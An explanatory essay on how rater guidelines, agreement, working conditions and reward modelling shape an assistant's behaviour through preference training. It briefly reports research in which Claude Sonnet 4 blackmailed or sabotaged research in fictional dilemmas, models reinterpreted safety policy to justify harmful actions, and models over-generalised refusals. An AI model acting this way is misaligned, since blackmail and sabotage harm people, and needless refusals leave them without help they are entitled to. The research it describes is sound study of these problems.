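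On average, 73% of the examples shown to a benchmark's crowdworkers shared its main pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions they wrote. In one benchmark, 36% of the examples asked for a name, with wording such as "what is the name". Crowdworkers used that pattern more often than the examples did, in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. In several benchmarks the pattern is "what" followed by a common verb such as "is" or "did", and people write many questions like that anyway. In one case only one of the seven examples had this pattern but about 40% of the questions did, so that example seems unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers reply that benchmarks for similar tasks had different patterns, each matching its own instructions.

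Their small experiment is more convincing. They asked graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68% of those written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the other task, the name pattern appeared in 32% and 8%. The students also used more varied wording when they had no examples. With only ten participants, the exact percentages don't mean much, but in both tasks the repeated wording was more common with examples. The 38% shows that "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration and that the examples caused only part of the repetition.

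To test how the repetition affected models, Parmar and colleagues trained them only on questions with the main pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The smaller version of T5, a language model from Google, averaged 55.9 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The larger version's average fell much less, from 54.5 to 50.

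The biggest drop was on a benchmark of numerical questions, many of which begin with phrases like "how many field goals". A specialised model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 on those questions and 31.8 on the others. After training on both kinds, it scored 78.9 on the others. Some of that gain may come from more training data, but the model could clearly answer the other questions once it had trained on some of them.

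With the full training data, T5's average gap shrank to four points for the smaller version and less than two for the larger one. BART, another language model, still had a gap of about five points in both sizes. These models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern assistant.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with data for training an assistant. The findings probably apply best to raters who write prompts or demonstrations, since they also have to produce text after reading examples. For raters who choose between two finished answers, the nearest evidence is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous labeling task showed anchoring bias, shifting their judgements towards a language model's suggestions. Sample answers may have a weaker effect because they usually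 respond to a different prompt, while the model's suggestions were about the items being labeled. The study doesn't establish whether experts would be less susceptible.

Parmar and colleagues suggest collecting varied examples, showing each worker a different random selection, and checking for repeated wording while the work is still going on. Different selections make sense for people who write demonstrations, because the developer wants variety. It's probably better to show people who compare answers the same borderline cases, because the developer wants them all to apply the same standard.

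### Safety demonstrations

Scale AI's 46-page guide for a project called Air Galoshes, which also came to light in 2025, explains how to write safety demonstrations. These are answers that teach a model how to handle a risky request, which might mean refusing, answering in general terms or pointing the user to help. A sample answer in such a guide shows the rater what separates an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one, and the rater may also use it as a template for text that the model will imitate.

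If every sample refusal opens with an apology, many raters will write apologies, and the model will train on them. Similarly, if every demonstration that mentions a weapon is a refusal, the model may refuse to tell a museum visitor how a medieval crossbow worked. In 2022, when OpenAI's researchers were considering teaching their models to refuse more often, they warned that a model could over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests.

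OpenAI had few demonstrations that could have taught the difference. Raters marked only about 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, versus about 7% of the comparison prompts. In a set that small, answers from a few raters with the same habit can make up a large share. A separate guide for safety demonstrations can fix the shortage, but it should require both harmless and dangerous requests, with some wording in common. Surge's two questions about office buildings would be a good start if raters wrote a full answer to each.

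### Giving the model the reason

Even a varied set of demonstrations can fit more than one explanation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training two copies of a small language model on different documents about why an assistant likes certain cheeses. In one set, the reason was that the assistant prefers affordable things, and in the other, that it favours things associated with America. Both copies then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

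The first copy then favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The chats about cheese were consistent with both reasons, so the earlier documents determined which reason the model extended to other subjects. An assistant trained only on raters' work isn't trained on such documents, even if Surge explains its joke rule well to contractors.

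Raters could put the reason in the demonstration itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried something similar with model-written text. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly in similar dilemmas reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts was also more likely to discuss its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

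Kutasov and colleagues repeated some measurements with datasets of equal size and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The extra instructions they gave the model to produce the better transcripts may also have improved the answers in other ways. No raters wrote these transcripts, and the dilemmas have little in common with everyday questions, so ordinary demonstrations may produce a larger or smaller gain.

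Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that explained them, and one of about the same length as the second that added many subrules instead. Explanations and subrules both improved the models' behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The researchers also measured how often a model's reasoning reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the other model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A longer list of banned phrases is a bit like a set of subrules, so it may well help, but explaining what's wrong with a preachy answer would probably help more.

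An assistant that explains its values every time it declines a request will sound preachy, and raters on a project like Mint would be right to mark it down. Any reason included in a demonstration therefore has to be brief and useful to the user. For example, "I can't help you get into someone else's office, but if you're locked out of your own, building security can let you in" gives the reason without lecturing.

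### Keeping useful disagreement

If raters mark down answers that sound judgmental, they may also mark down answers that disagree with the user. Psychiatric Times (2025) warned that chatbots that compulsively validate their users are very bad at "reality testing", or helping people check their beliefs against reality. The article argues that those who most need this help include people with severe psychiatric illness, conspiracy theorists and extremists. This is clinical opinion about validation in general, so it can't show that rules against preachiness have made any chatbot more agreeable. But the worry is reasonable, because people often express disagreement and disapproval in the same sentence.

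OpenAI's Lily contractors check answers for a patronising tone and are also supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. A man might write, for example, that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. One answer could scold him for believing nonsense. Another could be friendly and help him decode the messages. A third, just as friendly, could tell him the neighbours almost certainly aren't doing this, ask how he has been sleeping, and suggest he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts.

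A rule against preachiness is enough for a rater to reject the scolding answer, but it doesn't help them choose between the other two. A strict rater might even mark down the third answer for giving advice the man didn't ask for. Instructions that ban a judging tone should therefore include both friendly answers and explain that the third is better because it tells him the truth.

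## How raters turn instructions into ratings

Suppose a former teacher applies for work rating chatbot answers. Before she rates anything, the company checks how closely her judgement matches its own. In 2022 OpenAI gave applicants four tests:

- They flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and answers, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent, judgemental or political text.
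- They ranked several answers to each customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- They wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers couldn't score the last test objectively, so they made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results. They included that test because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, and for legal reasons they couldn't hire contractors by demographic group.

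The first three tests favour applicants who think like the researchers. If the teacher sees nothing sensitive in a joke about a politician that the researchers flagged, she loses marks whether she read it carelessly or has a different sense of what is offensive. Such screening removes some careless people and some with unusual views, so the ratings probably cover a narrower range of opinion than the applicants held. The question about cultural groups offsets this only slightly, because people can recognise an insult without agreeing on how serious it is. The narrowing helps if the instructions are prescriptive but loses information if they are descriptive.

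Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose raters differently the same year. They invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. From the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and the writing was easier to spot-check than the judgements. This selection doesn't directly penalise unusual opinions, but such a small group can hold only a limited range of them.

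### Training, gold labels and the clock

OpenAI trained its raters at the start of the project, but raters at large vendors may get less help. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 15% called their training highly effective, 49% called it moderately effective, and 36% said it wasn't effective. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

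According to the survey's summary, 87% of workers regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, 46% said this happens several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month. Even 46% is bad, since a rater who doesn't understand a task several times a week will often be guessing.

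Once the teacher starts work, the vendor can include some tasks that already have gold labels and score her on them. This helps catch raters who aren't reading, and if she sees her mistakes, she also learns what the authors want. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks but doesn't train them for the more complicated work.

Gold labels work best when the instructions determine the answer. Any careful rater can tell whether a summary contains a name that wasn't in the original. A gold label for which of two good replies is warmer is much harder to defend, and a rater who disagrees with it may be as careful as the person who wrote it. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy after almost no training, from raters working with Google Docs that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. If accuracy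 meant matching gold labels, 97% might be reasonable for checking names in a summary, but it would be unrealistic for preferences between answers. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Time limits also affect how carefully raters can follow the instructions. For a September 2025 Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers who rated Google's AI products. One said her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words, sometimes more. If a task contains two such answers, reading them takes about four minutes, which leaves 11 to check the claims, apply the guidelines and choose between them.

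Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started after less than a week of training. Her managers first told her that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". One task was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She told Bansal that she had pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for the information she was editing.

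Google's guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, let raters grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater could follow the guidelines and still approve a wrong dose that looked plausible.

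In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for their tasks, and more than half of those said this time was often too short for accurate work. A third of workers skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the time limits. Some interviewees said they got no pay for extra time. A former worker on Outlier said a task with a one-hour limit expired after the hour, and the worker got nothing for it.

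Time limits probably lead raters to give style more weight than the instructions' writers intended. The teacher can see at a glance that an answer is long, friendly and neatly arranged, but she has to do a search to check a dose, and she will usually skip it if she is short of time. None of these accounts compares the same raters' work under different time limits, so we don't know how large the effect is.

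### How to measure agreement

A company can check the teacher's ratings against a colleague's by giving them the same answers. Suppose the two raters each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Colleague: safe | Colleague: unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Teacher: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers and agree that 85 are safe and 5 are unsafe. Their raw agreement is 90%, but they disagree on 10 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe.

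Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance. The teacher and her colleague each call 90% of answers safe. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

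kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had called half the answers safe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Many researchers in language processing treat 0.6 to 0.8 as good enough.

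Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters OpenAI had screened for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when they compared answers. If raters pick either answer equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.45. A separate group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have improved the ratings in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that it made raters more consistent with one another.

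Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which they called poor. That is a kappa of about 0.26 under the same assumption about chance. OpenAI's figure is for raters agreeing with each other and Anthropic's is for raters agreeing with researchers, so the gap between them doesn't show which group was more careful. Anthropic's raters also had much looser instructions. But the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, and the raters still often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

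More recent figures are no better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two sets of comparisons, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited online through Prolific rated 900 answers from AI assistants. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.320 on alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The study included attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The tasks and measures differ too much to show that agreement has fallen since 2022, but modest agreement is clearly common.

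### Why raters disagree

Suppose the teacher and her colleague are comparing the two answers about ginger tea for someone having chemotherapy. She prefers the long answer that gets ginger's origin wrong, and he prefers the short, accurate one. She may prefer the long answer because she skimmed it and missed the mistake. Or they may both have read carefully, but she took the question as a request for a recipe and he took it as a medical question. Or they may agree that it is medical, but she thinks the right amount of ginger matters more to a sick person than where ginger comes from.

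Two raters may disagree because one read too quickly, because they interpret the instructions differently (for example, on whether a recipe counts as medical advice), or because they have different views of what a patient needs. Slower reading would fix the first problem and a ruling on what counts as medical advice would fix the second, but neither would resolve the third. The votes look the same in all three cases, so it helps to record the raters' reasons. Showing a rater the same pair of responses again a month later also helps, since raters who weren't paying attention are more likely to change their answers.

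Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how often raters disagree for reasons like these in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The researchers set aside cases in which raters reported only ties or slight preferences. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes to each, often more than one.

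The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Formatting played a part in 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Length and formatting are mostly matters of taste, but a company can set rules for them. If the instructions call for short answers to simple questions, a rater who still picks the long one has probably missed the rule.

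Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22% of the disagreements. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what being a server was like, and the other showed a command prompt, ready for input. Both are reasonable readings. Instructions can't cover every odd prompt, but they can tell raters whether to guess the more likely meaning or accept any sensible one.

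Some disagreements were about values. MultiPref's raters split over two answers to a person who asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one that rejected the idea and one that offered methods. Safety played a part in 16% of MultiPref's disagreements, and differences between two refusals in 20%. Neither appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. How often values divide raters evidently depends a good deal on the prompts and answers they see.

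Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. This category includes both errors that some raters missed, through carelessness or lack of expertise, and honest differences over how serious an error was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. They are probably right, but they may have underestimated carelessness. If a bored rater picks at random between two answers and one is much longer, an outsider will easily mistake the choice for a preference about length.

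Raters also disagree because they have to give one verdict on several things at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, and their agreement with the researchers rose too. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how raters weighed helpfulness against safety, but about a third of the separate judgements still didn't match.

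### How much room the principles leave

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call a rater's freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". They measure it by comparing the rater's overall choice with the answer that best fits each principle. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One answer tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another assures the user that they are healthy and should relax and sleep.

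Suppose a rater compares two answers, one better at referring the user to an expert and the other better at reducing anxiety. The list of principles doesn't settle which matters more, so she has to decide. One choice reveals little, but her choices over many such pairs show which principles she usually puts first, even if she has never thought about it. She also has discretion when no principle favours either answer, as might happen with two equally accurate limericks. When all the principles that apply favour the same answer, Buyl and colleagues treat choosing the other one as an arbitrary use of discretion.

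They applied the method to two public sets of safety comparisons, including the one Anthropic's crowdworkers produced in 2022, and found that raters had too much discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. The charge of arbitrariness seems too harsh for Anthropic's raters, who never received a list of principles. A rater who rejected an accurate, careful answer because it rambled might look arbitrary if the principles didn't mention rambling. The result is better evidence that the principles describe raters' choices poorly than that the raters had no reasons.

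Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also have to apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. But courts build up precedents slowly, and other people can review and correct those precedents. A preference comparison records which response the rater preferred but not why, and a model trained on these preferences may repeat the raters' judgments in millions of conversations.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

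Some companies want raters to resolve their disagreements before the ratings go any further. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that other raters received the same cases she had rated, and that raters whose answers differed held a consensus meeting. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such groups. This is one worker's account, and some meetings surely clear up misreadings. But if the company measures agreement after the meeting, the score will be perfect whether a rater was persuaded or just gave in.

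Friendly discussion can also produce misleading agreement. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (*Common Law Annotations*, 2023) divided 12 researchers into six pairs and asked them to score chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were. Starting from the same one-sentence definitions, each pair scored 50 replies independently, discussed their differences for half an hour, and tried again, aiming for an average kappa of 0.7. The pairs then wrote guidelines for others to use.

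Two of the pairs rescored the same 50 replies after each discussion until they reached the target of 0.7, then moved on to 50 new ones. Both reached 0.7 on the second set as well, after fewer attempts. But on all three qualities, the researchers agreed more with their own partners than with members of the other pair. Each pair had made up its own rules for hard cases. The other four pairs got new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7.

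If one pair accepts spelling mistakes in a humanlike reply because people make them, and another pair marks them down, both pairs can have an excellent kappa, but at most one is measuring what the developer meant by "humanlike". Lee and colleagues also cite SummEval, an earlier study of summaries, in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and so did experts, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. The comparison between the two successful pairs involved only four people, so it can't show how much teams usually differ, but it does show that a team can reach a standard target for agreement without agreeing with another team.

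High agreement can also come from a bad rule. If raters must reject every answer containing "it's important to remember", they will agree almost perfectly, but they will also reject useful warnings that contain the phrase. To find out whether the rule is right, somebody has to compare the ratings with what the developer wanted, or with what happens to the people who use the answers.

### Removal and raters who use AI

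Raters keep their jobs only if their own scores satisfy the vendor, and they may not know what those scores measure. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 14% of workers said the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was locked out for three months for "violating community guidelines", until a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated flag was the only reason.

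Raters in that position have good reason to submit whatever they think a reviewer expects, even when they read the instructions differently. This would raise agreement and hide problems in the instructions. If ten raters think a gold label is wrong but all learn to match it, the label's author will see ten correct answers.

Some raters get their answers from another chatbot. Cox (2026) reports on this in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drawing on internal documents and accounts from three contractors on various OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted doing it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is one contractor's impression, and nobody has published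 a count. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

People who check other contractors' work have to spot AI use without AI detectors, which one of the documents forbids and calls unreliable. The same document bans Grammarly and AI translation. The checkers look for repeated words, machine-like punctuation and work that arrives suspiciously fast, and judge the overall pattern. They are not allowed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. A contractor who writes quickly and often uses dashes could therefore have trouble showing that she didn't use AI.

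Gold labels may not help much in catching contractors who copy an AI model's verdicts. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the AI model o3 scored 0.583 for agreement with the average human rating, well above the 0.320 for individual people. The task was different from OpenAI's, but a contractor who copied a good model's verdicts could plausibly look more reliable than an honest colleague. The company would then be paying for human judgement but getting a model's, and it couldn't detect this from the agreement figures.

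A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one, though they doubted it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. Gold labels should fairly quickly catch someone who always picks the worst answer. Random choices are a little harder to spot, because about half will be right when there are two answers. A saboteur who answers carefully whenever a task looks like a test would be even harder to catch.

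Other raters can outvote a saboteur only if they judge the same answers. In 2022, most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one rater each, because more would have cost too much. A bad choice in one of those comparisons goes into the training data unless a reviewer happens to check it.

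## How ratings become a model's dispositions

Raters make choices, but a model trains on numbers. Most reward models get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating how good competitors are from a record of who beat whom. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that only the gap between two scores affects which answer wins:

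P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the user's prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A. A's score, or reward, is r(x, A). The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The gap between the two scores equals the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that A wins. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1.39, which is about ln 4, A wins four times for every loss, or 80% of the time.

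A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding ten to every score would leave the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that its raters' demonstrations averaged zero.

### From choices to scores

To fit the scores to the raters' choices, training uses a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted a comparison:

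loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The rater preferred answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser). The loss is close to zero if the reward model gave the winner a much higher score, and large if it gave the loser a much higher score. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from one ranking, so a prompt with nine ranked answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

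Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain the phrase "it's important to remember", and they reject the phrase in 80 of them. If the reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores answers with the phrase lower by ln 4 (about 1.39), the average loss falls to 0.50. A gap of 3 would fit the 80 pairs better, but it would raise the loss on the other 20 enough to bring the average to 0.65. The average loss is lowest when the gap is ln 4, which corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that raters will reject the phrase.

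The gap therefore depends on how consistently raters apply a rule, not on how strongly it is worded. "Never reward this phrase" and "try to avoid this phrase" produce the same gap if raters follow them equally often.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the model trains to get high rewards from the reward model. If it did only that, it might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one trained on demonstrations. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer this probability:

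π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. β sets the strength of the penalty, and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the sum of π₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The formula follows from the definition of the penalty. Drift is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift. This quantity can be rewritten as β ln Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the new model and the formula above. The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the quantity is highest when the model matches the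 formula. Direct preference optimization uses a rearranged version of this result.

Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, an answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however much raters would have liked it. Preference training therefore changes how often the model does things it can already do. This is probably one reason developers collect demonstrations first.

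### One clause from start to finish

As an idealised example with invented numbers, suppose the starting model writes "it's important to remember" in 40% of its answers, and the instructions require raters to mark the phrase down, as Google's Mint guidelines did with preachy phrases. Suppose also that raters follow this instruction in 80% of comparisons between an answer with the phrase and one without it, and that β is 0.5.

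The reward gap is ln 4, so the formula multiplies the probability of each answer with the phrase by exp(−ln 4 / 0.5) = 1/4² = 1/16, relative to a similar answer without it. The odds of seeing the phrase start at 40 to 60, or 0.667, and dividing by 16 lowers them to 0.042, which means the phrase now appears in 4% of answers. Z(x) cancels because it divides both kinds of answer equally.

If raters follow the clause in only 60% of comparisons, the gap is ln 1.5, the odds fall by a factor of 2.25, and the phrase still appears in about 23% of answers. The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

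| Comparisons that follow the clause | Reward gap | Odds divided by | Answers with the phrase after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 23% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 11% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 4% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 81 | 0.8% |

The instructions are the same in every row. An outsider who read a leaked copy could tell that the company wanted the assistant to use the phrase less, but not whether the assistant would use it in 31% of its answers or in fewer than 1%.

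The result is just as sensitive to β. With a β of 1, 80% compliance would leave the phrase in about 14% of answers. OpenAI used a much weaker penalty for InstructGPT, with a β of 0.02, after finding that values of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings. At 0.02, even 55% compliance would cut the phrase's odds more than 20,000-fold if training reached the optimum, so a slight preference among raters would nearly eliminate the phrase. Real training presumably stops far short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to which habits will grow or shrink than to how common they will end up.

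### Where the illustration fails

The calculation assumes that the phrase lowers an answer's score by the same amount in every conversation, but raters may reject it when someone wants help cancelling dinner and accept it when someone wants to drive home drunk. A good reward model can learn that difference because it scores the answer together with the prompt. The gap then varies with the prompt, and the phrase will become rare in some conversations and stay common in others.

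The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all raters share one set of scores. The 80% could mean that every rater follows the clause four times out of five, or that four raters out of five always follow it and the fifth never does. Both cases produce a score gap of ln 4. In the second case, the raters disagree about the phrase, but the reward model learns a mild preference that none of them has.

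Careless rating reduces the gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the gap by a number θ, which is close to 1 for a good rater and smaller for a noisier one. If good raters follow the phrase clause 80% of the time, raters with a θ of 0.29 follow it 60% of the time. Careful raters who hardly mind the phrase would produce the same ratings as these hurried ones, so the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. In the illustration, with the same instructions, rushing the raters would leave the phrase in 23% of answers instead of 4%.

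With enough comparisons, random mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer, but mistakes that raters share do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may change what raters notice, tolerate and reward, and that raters under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction. If so, a thousand tired raters would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The paper presents this as a plausible claim to test, and the effect is not yet established.

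Some raters may have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever is in front of them. The researchers examined two datasets of human feedback and removed the most inconsistent raters. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that change may come from losing those raters' real opinions along with their noise, but its size makes it hard to assume that the inconsistencies cancel out.

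Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual model works reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views and can express them through the task. A rule banning a phrase comes close to meeting these conditions, much closer than a criterion such as "appropriately warm". They also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant emotionally supportive, will pass any consistency test.

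The reward model also has to learn the right gap between scores from limited data. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than that, so the models predicted a new rater's choices nearly as well as another rater would have.

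Other reward models do much worse. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten of them on a cleaned version of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which GPT-4 had relabeled. Some barely beat chance, and one chose the better answer in only 25% of a set of helpfulness comparisons. The researchers then trained a language model with each of four reward models of similar size. More accurate reward models mostly produced better results, but the language model trained with the most accurate one ranked second on helpfulness.

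The result of training depends on the starting model as well as the reward model's accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared four public reward models across several starting models and found that which reward model produced the best results depended on the starting model. In the idealised formula, the starting model affects only the starting probabilities, but in real training it also affects which answers the reward model scores and how quickly the model improves.

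### Learning the wrong feature

Even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly may rely on the wrong feature of the answers. People often write "it's important to remember" just before they object to something. Suppose that in every comparison the answer with the phrase also disagrees with the user, while the other answer agrees. Raters follow the clause 80% of the time, so the reward model needs a reward gap of ln 4 between the two answers to match their choices. The gap can come entirely from the phrase, entirely from the disagreement, or partly from each. The loss is the same in all three cases, so training on these comparisons doesn't favor the correct one.

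If the reward model splits the gap evenly between the phrase and the disagreement, disagreement lowers an answer's reward by ln 2 even when the phrase is absent. With a β of 0.5, the odds of a polite disagreement fall by a factor of four. An assistant that disagreed politely in 40% of such conversations would now do so in about 14%. Training made the assistant less preachy, as the company asked, but also more agreeable, even though no rater penalised disagreement for its own sake.

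The company would need comparisons that separate the two features, because more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. For example, raters could compare a polite disagreement without the phrase to an answer that simply agrees. The company could also detect the phrase with a separate automatic rule, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons might still penalise disagreement.

A reward model can also learn to favour length and style because they correlate with what raters like. If raters like detail and detailed answers are usually longer, the model may give high scores to padding. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) compared a public reward model's labels with people's judgements and found that the model matched the majority's choice in 71.4% of cases. The paper suggests that known biases towards length, style and fluency may explain some of the disagreement, but it didn't measure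 how much.

Confidence is a subtler example, because raters can mistake it for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowdworkers found with those experts found. Crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

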